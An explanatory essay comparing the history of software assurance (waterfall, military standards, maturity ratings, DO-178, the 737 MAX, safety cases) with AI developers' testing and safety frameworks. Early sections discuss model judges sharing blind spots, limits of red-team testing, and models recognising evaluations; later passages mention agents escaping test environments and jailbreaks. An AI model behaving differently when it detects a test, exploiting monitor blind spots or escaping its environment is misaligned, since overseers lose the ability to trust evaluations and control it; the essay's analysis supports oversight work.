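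Language models share mistakes in other subjects too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, of 349 models and questions with more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

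Random choice is a low baseline for how often models would agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models look wrong together. But a majority vote still fails when most models choose the same tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were right were often outnumbered.

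This matters for safety because developers use models to grade and monitor other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A second model is still useful, but its approval is weaker evidence than approval from an independent checker.

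### Testing AI models

AI developers can avoid one of Butler and Finelli's difficulties because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. For short tasks, they could run three million trials, enough to support a claim that the model fails no more than once in a million uses. But someone has to decide whether each result is a failure. Three million results are too many for people to read, and a model that reads them may miss the failures it would have made itself.

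The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and developers' published results are often not based on them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero failure rates that AI developers have reported. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google varied the number of attempts from 5 to 30 according to the difficulty of the challenge. A thousand attempts at one task provide good evidence about that task but little about others. Some reports gave no number of trials, which makes "0 percent" impossible to interpret. If there were 20 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, whereas with 10,000 it could be at most 0.03 percent.

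The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program has no single reliability, because the same operating system may crash often at one site and rarely at another. Many people use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer never considered, so no list of test tasks can be a fair sample of its uses. Some users are also attackers, who try repeatedly. A thousand tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. If each attack independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding within 500 attempts. For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing a model from the outside gives "very low confidence".

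Varying test prompts helps developers find more kinds of failure, but it does not help them measure very rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, below a harm rate set by the number of trials, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. For example, a model that does harm once in a million uses has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a thousand tests in a row. A harmless model would pass them too, so passing hardly distinguishes the two.

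A model that recognises a test creates a worse problem, because more trials do not reduce it. The 3/n bound applies only to behaviour under test, so if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a billion clean trials may provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether one such model was aligned, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results were unreliable.

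A developer also cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test because it never mentions one. The same study examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all of them. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal states may differ because test prompts are worded differently, and the result does not show that the models act on the difference. Li and colleagues' software measures how easily models can identify a particular evaluation, so developers could use it to find the most obvious tests and make them more realistic.

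### What testing does well

Testing is very good at finding frequent failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a hundred, a test of 300 representative conversations has a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Testing can also disprove a claim of safety, since one harmful action shows that an agent's safeguards can fail. It can show whether a new version is better than the last, and regression tests catch many old faults that return. These uses don't require estimating failure rates as low as one in a billion.

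Developers can sometimes study a rare failure more easily by counting something more common. For example, a model may almost never give complete instructions for a weapon but fairly often give partial ones. If graders count the partial answers as well, a few thousand tests may be enough to show whether a new safeguard reduces them. The developer still needs a reason to think that complete answers will become rarer too.

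Testing can also confirm moderate reliability, so engineers can design a system that needs only moderate reliability from its software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

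An AI developer could do the same by setting a testable limit on how often an agent attempts something harmful and adding a separate guard to block the attempts. A second language model is a doubtful guard if it shares the agent's blind spots. A simple program that checks every action against a list of permissions is less likely to be misled by text that misleads the agent. Even so, if the agent attempts harm once in a thousand tasks and the guard misses one harmful action in a thousand, the developer cannot multiply the two rates and promise one failure in a million tasks. The agent may be most likely to do harm in situations that nobody foresaw, and the list of permissions is also most likely to be wrong in those situations.

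## Did process standards and maturity ratings work?

A buyer who cannot tell from tests whether software is good enough can try to control how the supplier makes it. A process standard is a rule about how people develop and document software, rather than how the finished product must behave. The US Department of Defense, the largest customer for software in the 1980s, relied heavily on such rules. It first prescribed the order of the work and later rated the companies that did it. Both practices made suppliers easier to supervise, but there is little evidence that they made software better. AI developers now write their own rules of this kind, and governments are starting to require them.

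### The waterfall

Winston Royce had spent nine years working on software for planning and controlling space missions when he published *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* in 1970. The paper sets out seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operation. Later writers called this the waterfall, because the work flows down from each step to the next.

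Royce believed in the sequence but wrote that the plain version "is risky and invites failure". Developers don't find out how fast the program runs or how much memory it needs until testing, near the end. Changing a few lines usually corrects a mistake in an orbital formula, but a program that is too slow may need a new design, or even new requirements, and Royce thought the cost or schedule could then double.

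Royce proposed five additions. Designers should sketch the program before the analysts start, so that everyone knows the limits on memory and time. If the program is the first of its kind, the team should build it twice, spending perhaps the first ten months of a thirty-month project on a pilot version. Someone other than the author should read all the code, and testers should try every path through it. The customer should make formal commitments at several points before delivery. Above all, he wanted extensive documentation. He thought 30 pages were enough to specify $5 million of hardware, but that software of the same price needed about 1,500. When he reviewed a project with very bad documentation, his first advice was to replace its managers and stop all other work until the documents were acceptable.

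Some writers treat Royce as the waterfall's champion and others as its first critic. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a chapter on the history of the idea, warns that both readings depend on selective quotation. Royce called the approach "fundamentally sound" and thought his additions would remove most of the risk. Of those additions, documents are easier for a buyer to require in a contract than a pilot version that the team will throw away.

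### DoD-STD-2167

In 1985 the Department of Defense issued DoD-STD-2167, a standard for contractors who wrote military software. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) describes it as a strict waterfall that went through the steps once, with documents marking the end of each. The standard's principal author later told Larman and Basili that he regretted it. The people he consulted and the books he read had recommended the waterfall, and he had not heard of iterative development.

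The alternative was iterative development, in which a team builds a small working version, learns from it, revises the plan and repeats. Military contractors were already using it. In 1972 IBM adopted it for the command system of the first Trident submarine, which had more than a million lines of code and a $100,000 penalty for each day of delay. The team split the work into four stages of about six months each. Another IBM team built the space shuttle's main flight software in 17 rounds over 31 months, because the requirements kept changing. Its members still called the waterfall the ideal and sounded almost apologetic about departing from it. Larman and Basili advocated iteration and picked successful projects for their history, so it shows that iteration could work on large, critical systems, but not how often it succeeded.

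They also cite a review of military projects costing $37 billion in total, in which 75 percent failed or went unused. They do not say how the reviewers chose the projects or how comparable iterative projects fared, so the figure is weak evidence against the waterfall model.

The waterfall model was probably attractive mainly because officials could supervise it. An official can confirm that a requirements document has arrived and authorise a payment, but would find it much harder to confirm that a team has learned something useful from a prototype.

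In 1987 a task force under Brooks told the department to change its approach to military software. Its report, published by the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the department, said the rules codified "the best 1975 thinking". Since then, software developers had come to see setting the requirements as the hardest part of the job. Users often needed to try a prototype before they knew what they wanted, but the task force complained that a related directive "essentially forbids" this. It proposed paying competing companies to write specifications and build prototypes, and only then choosing one to build the system.

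The rules also left the department with fewer suppliers. They were supposed to keep competition fair, but a company needed so many specialists in regulations and paperwork that only about two dozen could regularly bid for large critical systems, and several of those were thinking of leaving.

The department loosened the standard in stages. The 1988 version, 2167A, left the choice of method to the contractor but kept the documents and milestones, so many people still read it as a waterfall standard. In December 1994 the department replaced it with MIL-STD-498, *Software Development and Documentation* (1994), which let requirements and design develop over several versions of a system. A 2000 policy stated a preference for gradual delivery. Yet in 2019 another advisory group, the Defense Innovation Board (2019), wrote that the 1987 study "pretty much said it all" and that little seemed to be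 changing. Changing the text of a standard had proved easier than changing the habits of the people who bought and sold software under it. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (Saravanos, 2025) finds that the method is still used in some fields and that its principles appear in newer hybrids.

### The Ada mandate

The department also tried to standardise the programming language. It had commissioned Ada to replace the many languages used in its weapons and other equipment, and in 1983 it told contractors to use Ada. An Ada compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs, and the language supports Parnas's information hiding.

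Brooks's task force judged that the mandate had been "technically premature" and the department's commitment to it weak. It also thought promoters had promised too much, so managers expected results that no language could deliver by itself. A central office tested whether each compiler handled the language correctly, but not whether it ran quickly or produced efficient programs. The task force found that the focus on passing these tests had slowed progress on both.

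The task force still wanted the department to enforce the mandate more firmly and make exceptions harder to get. But it also pointed out that the civilian market for purchased software had become more than ten times the size of the military one. Makers of programming tools had more customers elsewhere, so the department could no longer impose a language on everyone else, as it had with COBOL, a language for business programs. The department dropped the mandate in 1997, although engineers still use Ada in some aircraft, railway and space systems. Rust's record on Android suggests that strict checking by a compiler was a good idea. The department's mistake was to require Ada before the tools were ready, in a market it no longer controlled.

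### The Capability Maturity Model

By the mid-1980s the department also wanted to know which bidders could be trusted to deliver. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey, formerly of IBM, led work on a way to rate them. The result was the Capability Maturity Model. As Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*, explained it, developers' fundamental problem was that they could not manage the process of making software. Better tools were little use on a project in chaos. The model has five levels:

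| Level | Name | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Has no stable process and depends on the efforts of individuals |
| 2 | Repeatable | Plans and tracks projects, and controls changes, well enough to repeat a success on similar work |
| 3 | Defined | Uses a documented process throughout, trains people in it and reviews their work |
| 4 | Managed | Measures the process and the quality of the product, and sets numerical targets |
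| 5 | Optimizing | Changes the process, measures the effect and keeps the changes that help |

McConnell's *From Anarchy to Optimizing* explains that an organisation at the top maturity level might measure its defects per thousand lines of code, change its process, and adopt the change as its new standard if the defect rate falls.

The institute's *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (1992) describes how organisations could use the model to assess themselves and how buyers could use it to evaluate suppliers. In either case, a trained team used a questionnaire, interviewed staff and looked at project documents. Each level above the first had a list of required practices, and to reach a level an organisation had to satisfy its list and the lists for all lower levels. A company that measured its defects very well but planned its projects badly would therefore stay at level 1.

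Some buyers demanded a level 3 rating, so a company that wanted their contracts had to reach it whether or not its managers believed in the model. The number of organisations having a first assessment rose quickly. The institute learned of more first assessments in 1992 and 1993 than in all the earlier years combined.

Managers wanted to know whether the effort paid. The institute asked 20 early adopters for data, and 13 took part in the study that Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, reported:

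| Measure | Organisations | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 4 | 9–67% | 35% |
| Yearly gain in defects found before testing | 3 | 6–25% | 22% |
| Yearly cut in development time | 2 | 15–23% | 19% |
| Yearly cut in defects reported after release | 5 | 10–94% | 39% |
| Value returned per dollar spent | 5 | $4.00–$8.80 | $5.00 |

Each of these seemingly excellent results comes from very few organisations. The four productivity gains were 9, 12, 58 and 67 percent, so no organisation was close to the median of 35. The 67 percent came mainly from comparing two similar projects. The 58 percent counted reused code. Without that code, the gain would have been 28 percent and the median 20.

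Selection was a worse problem, because Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged that all the participants had good experiences and supplied data from successful projects. They also warned that gains in productivity might hide a loss of quality, since most organisations had not supplied a full set of measures, and that other changes had probably contributed to the gains. They wanted readers to treat the figures as what was possible in a favourable setting. Readers who see the fivefold return without those warnings may take it as what an ordinary company could expect.

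Some of the benefit may have come from inspections, which a team could adopt without a rating. All three gains in finding defects early came from inspections, and Fagan had published good evidence for them in 1976. One team at the Phoenix site of Bull, a computer company, skipped them. It found that each defect took about four times as long to find and fix in testing as it had with inspections on earlier projects, so it brought inspections back.

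The institute's follow-up survey, *After the Appraisal* (1995), conceded that there was very little published evidence and that nobody knew how widely the existing case studies applied. It covered a broader range of organisations and found that greater maturity appeared to bring benefits. But it relied on a questionnaire, so people who had worked to raise their organisation's rating were partly judging their own success. Published accounts of maturity programmes were also almost all positive, as one would expect if companies did not report their failures.

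Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan had attacked the ratings in 1991, when evaluators were still using an early yes-or-no questionnaire. They objected that a company's answers were reduced to one grade, that this grade could depend on a handful of questions, and that there was no good evidence it predicted how the company would perform on a contract. Humphrey and Bill Curtis replied that evaluators also checked the answers in interviews, which addressed the complaint about the questions better than the one about prediction.

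James Bach, a software tester who had worked at Apple and Borland, made a broader attack in 1994. He argued that the model had no real theory behind it and neglected the skill of the people doing the work. He said that successful software companies of the time would have received the lowest rating. He also expected managers to pursue the next level for its own sake and lose sight of the software. His examples have the same weakness as the institute's, because he chose companies that had survived. They do show that a company with a low rating could have great commercial success, which is hard to reconcile with the model's description of level 1 as near chaos.

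### The Agile reaction

In February 2001, seventeen advocates of lighter methods met in Utah and wrote the Agile Manifesto. They valued individuals and interactions above processes and tools, working software above comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. They also said the things they ranked lower had value, but many later admirers forgot this.

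Agile methods had plenty of discipline. In Extreme Programming, developers write the tests before the code. Scrum teams originally worked in fixed 30-day periods, each meant to produce something usable. A customer who tries a program every month learns more about it than one who reads a progress report. Brooks's task force had recommended a similar approach in 1987. Larman and Basili cite a 2001 study by Alan MacCormack, which found that iterative development was the leading factor in successful projects. They also cite a 1998 report from Standish, which defined success mostly as accurate forecasting. The evidence for Agile was therefore not much stronger than the evidence for what it replaced.

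Agile teams gave up some things that buyers and inspectors had wanted. Customers could no longer easily get a fixed price for a full list of functions. Outsiders had fewer documents to examine, which mattered more once the original developers had left. A monthly demonstration of working software can show that common cases work, but it will almost never reveal a fault that occurs once in a million uses. Agile was still usually a good choice for a shopping website, where developers can undo a mistake in minutes.

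### The developers' own frameworks

AI developers release models in much the same way, watching how people use them and then making changes. For the most serious dangers, though, they have gone back to written processes. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025.

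In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests each model and adds safeguards when a model comes close. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If it can, the company must have safeguards in place before release. A higher threshold is whether a model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. A model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development.

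All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover protection against theft of the model. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to tests meant to bring out everything the model can do. That is a serious gap, because if a test underestimates a model, the other measures may never apply.

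Unlike the Capability Maturity Model's ratings, these frameworks depend on measuring the product. But the measurements are often inconclusive, and the company interpreting them is usually the one that a bad result would hurt.

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, the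 political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

Competition was behind the last of these. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It adds a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

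*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the old commitment was never absolute, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Bach had worried about the opposite incentive, for companies to chase a rating. Williams and Freund ended up preferring an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, although they thought that dropping the promise made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

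Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it means that the pledge disappeared before the stage when the company expected it to be hardest to keep, which is also when it would have mattered most. No outside party could object effectively. An independent reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the model is extremely capable and the company considers the report significantly redacted. For the rest, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic can also rewrite its policy, and had issued three more versions by the end of May. A military contractor might ignore parts of DoD-STD-2167 but had no such power to change it.

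### Outside standards

AI developers can instead follow rules written by somebody else, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation, as they certified Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate applies to the management system, so two certified companies could release models that differ greatly in safety.

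The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about models. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those who sign the part on serious risks must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't set levels only for dangers they have already dealt with. A company could still have the problem Anthropic described, where it measures a model and cannot tell whether the model has reached a given level.

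Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, says the framework must also describe how the company follows recognised risk-management standards. A developer that breaks its own published rules may now be breaking the law, but it still writes those rules and can weaken them later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this as a first step. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may be ineffective, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose information, including reports of serious incidents, and gives officials a way to check it.

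California is now considering going further. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January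 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Newsom has already signed bills that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

A compulsory standard would deal with Anthropic's complaint about competitors better than any voluntary one, because every developer it covered would bear similar costs. It is less clear what the auditors would check. If the state's standard consists mainly of required documents, they will certify that the documents exist. The standard could also go out of date much faster than the military's rules did. DoD-STD-2167 was about ten years behind good practice when it appeared, whereas tests written for one year's AI models may be too easy for the next year's.

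### When there is no product to measure against

All these schemes have the same weakness. Documents can show that people followed a process, but not that the product is safe. A contractor could deliver every document on time and build the wrong system, and an approved Ada compiler could produce slow programs. This suggests that regulators should test products and leave methods to the developers.

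Nobody has a reliable measure of whether a general-purpose AI model is safe, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that testing alone cannot establish that a dangerous failure is extremely rare. The people deciding whether to release a model must therefore rely partly on how its developer made and examined it, as aviation authorities do with flight software. A process rule can also apply before anyone has been hurt, and it can produce the evidence that a later product standard would need, which is Singer and colleagues' main argument for disclosure.

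The record suggests choosing process rules that give outsiders something they can use to find faults. Inspections, for example, produced a list of specific errors. Rules for AI could require a developer to keep its training data and rewards, so that investigators can trace unwanted behavior as OpenAI traced the goblins. They could also require it to record every safety test it ran, including the ones with unwelcome results, and someone outside the company could choose some of the tests. A rule requiring a risk committee would be easier to enforce, but the committee's minutes would reveal much less about the model.

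## Why did flight software become dependable, and can AI developers copy it?

Since testing alone cannot show that flight software is safe enough, aviation authorities judge it largely by how its makers developed and checked it. The results have been very good. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure to verify its software. Accidents have come from requirements that specified the wrong behavior. Getting the requirements right is even harder for the developer of a general-purpose AI model than for an aircraft manufacturer.

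### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the engineering of a critical system to eight steps. One of their examples is an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude.

1. Environment: engineers describe what the autopilot will have to deal with, including the aerodynamics of the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and how each sensor fails and how often.
2. System requirements: they state what the autopilot must achieve, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range, but not how.
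3. Hazard analysis: they search for circumstances in which the autopilot could lead to harm. For example, it might pitch the nose down when nobody has asked it to.
4. Safety requirements: they set limits on such events. For the worst ones, they must not expect a single occurrence in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation: they check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can add hazards of its own, since a fire extinguisher in the electronics bay may also fail, so they repeat the earlier steps until the list stops growing.
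6. System specification: they decide how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage, or later while programming, reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
7. Implementation and verification: programmers write the software, and checkers establish that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Safety case: the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the earlier steps have made the autopilot acceptably safe. The argument helps the authorities decide whether the aircraft may enter service.

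Most of this work concerns the aircraft and its surroundings, not the code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, because the same program might be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another whose sensors fail more often.

### DO-178

A standard called DO-178 covers the software part of the process, mainly steps 6 and 7. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the first version in the early 1980s and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. The law doesn't require manufacturers to follow it, but the FAA accepts software that does, and manufacturers rarely seek approval any other way.

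The manufacturer assigns each program a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as showing that the code matches the design, and how many of those objectives someone other than the author must check.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
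| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or slightly more work | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The independent checker may work for the same company as the author. The level comes from the hazard analysis, so if engineers underrate a hazard in step 3, they will also check the software less thoroughly in step 7.

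Developers must also keep records that link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this traceability. A reviewer can use the records to find untested requirements and code that isn't linked to any requirement. When a requirement changes, engineers can look up which code and tests to re-examine.

Level A software must meet a further rule about tests, called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The Airbus A320 provides a convenient example. After landing, panels called spoilers rise from its wings and press the aircraft onto its wheels so that the brakes can grip. Fully opening them in the air could be disastrous, so the computer has to establish that the aircraft is on the ground. In the early 1990s it let the spoilers open, in simplified form, if

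(A and B) or C

where A means that the left main landing gear is carrying weight, B that the right one is, and C that the wheels are spinning fast. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. MC/DC requires, for each condition, a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: left gear loaded | B: right gear loaded | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers may open |
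|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. A rule with ten conditions typically needs 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The four tests can still miss a mistake. If a programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", all four would pass. The program would fail only when the wheels were spinning but the left gear carried no weight. A different fourth test, with only the right gear loaded and the wheels spinning, would also satisfy MC/DC and would catch the error. This is one reason DO-178 requires people to review the code and derive the tests from the requirements, and uses coverage to measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the program.

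Testing this rule could not have helped the Lufthansa A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in September 1993, because the software did exactly what its specification said. The pilots had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first and skimmed over the water without spinning fast enough. With A and C both false, the spoilers stayed shut until the left wheels came down about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The official inquiry mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but it also cited the design that had kept the brakes from working.

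### When the requirement is wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby say that all failures of modern aircraft trace to step 5, requirements validation, and possibly to the steps before it. They present this as the industry's experience and do not list the accidents. Their claim is about accidents, so a bug caught before it causes one does not contradict it. In 2015, for example, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose its electrical power if its generator control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a counter in their software would overflow. Verification had missed the bug, but Boeing found it in a laboratory before it hurt anyone.

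The checks behind this record are fairly ordinary and involve very little formal proof. People read the code, tools search it for common mistakes, and testers run it. The work is slow and expensive, but manufacturers know how to do it. Hazard analysis depends much more on skill and experience, because no tool can list dangers nobody has thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the Boeing 737 MAX as their example of a failure in the early steps. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS was for unusual high-speed turns, and it acted only if the wing met the air at a steep angle and the g-force was high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition, and raised the limit on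 each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow, although the aircraft carried two. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later.

Boeing's hazard analysis had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested false activations in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. MCAS worked as specified in two fatal crashes. In October 2018, a false reading on a Lion Air flight made it push the nose down more than twenty times, and 189 people died. Another 157 died in an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March.

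The FAA might have questioned Boeing's assumption, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. It has long let manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf, because it cannot hire enough engineers to do it all. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test, but none told the agency. Delegation meant that the people most likely to notice the design mistake worked for a company with a delivery date to meet, although it did not cause the mistake. Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees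 at the end of 2020.

### Safety cases

A good safety case makes assumptions like Boeing's explicit. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. For MCAS, Boeing might have claimed that a false activation would not endanger the aircraft, argued that pilots would correct it in time, and cited the simulator trials as evidence. A critical reader could then have asked whether the trials included the alarms.

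British regulators developed safety cases for nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to argue that their platform was safe instead of only showing that they had followed the rules. This makes them think about the hazards of their own platform, but it also gives them a reason to write a persuasive document whether or not the platform is safe.

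The standard warning about safety cases comes from the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case from BAE Systems, which finished it the year before the accident. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly.

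Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but short, easy to understand and written as far as possible by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of collecting reasons to think there were none.

### The dispute over transfer

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineers, and in 2021 he called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. The following year he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of the right behaviour and tolerable error rates for each area in which people use AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a capable person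 can.

Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at an engineering company, where colleagues built a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to measure, how often, and how much error was allowed. They understood it well enough to predict its behavior, and they tested it mainly to compare detailed measurements with their predictions. Even if the sensor passed a test, a discrepancy could warn them that they had overlooked something. They couldn't test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

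Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for a general agent. His example is an AI asked to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 even Bezos could not have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. Such an agent would be valuable because it could do things its owners could not describe in advance.

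Byrnes does not dismiss engineers' methods, because highly capable agents spreading through the world might gain power that people could never take back. Like the sensor, they would have to behave well the first time. He therefore thinks developers must at least understand such agents deeply before deploying them, though he admits he does not know how to reach that understanding. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an agent's motives rather than its actions. He thinks companies racing to build AGI have neither the time nor the culture for this work.

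One reader objected that Byrnes had set the target too high. Car makers can make brakes reliable without first solving every problem that cars cause in society, the reader argued, and AI developers could likewise aim to resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replied that this was like testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in freezing rain. A model that is reliable in familiar situations can still fail in strange ones. Users keep finding prompts that get around models' restrictions, despite years of work to prevent this.

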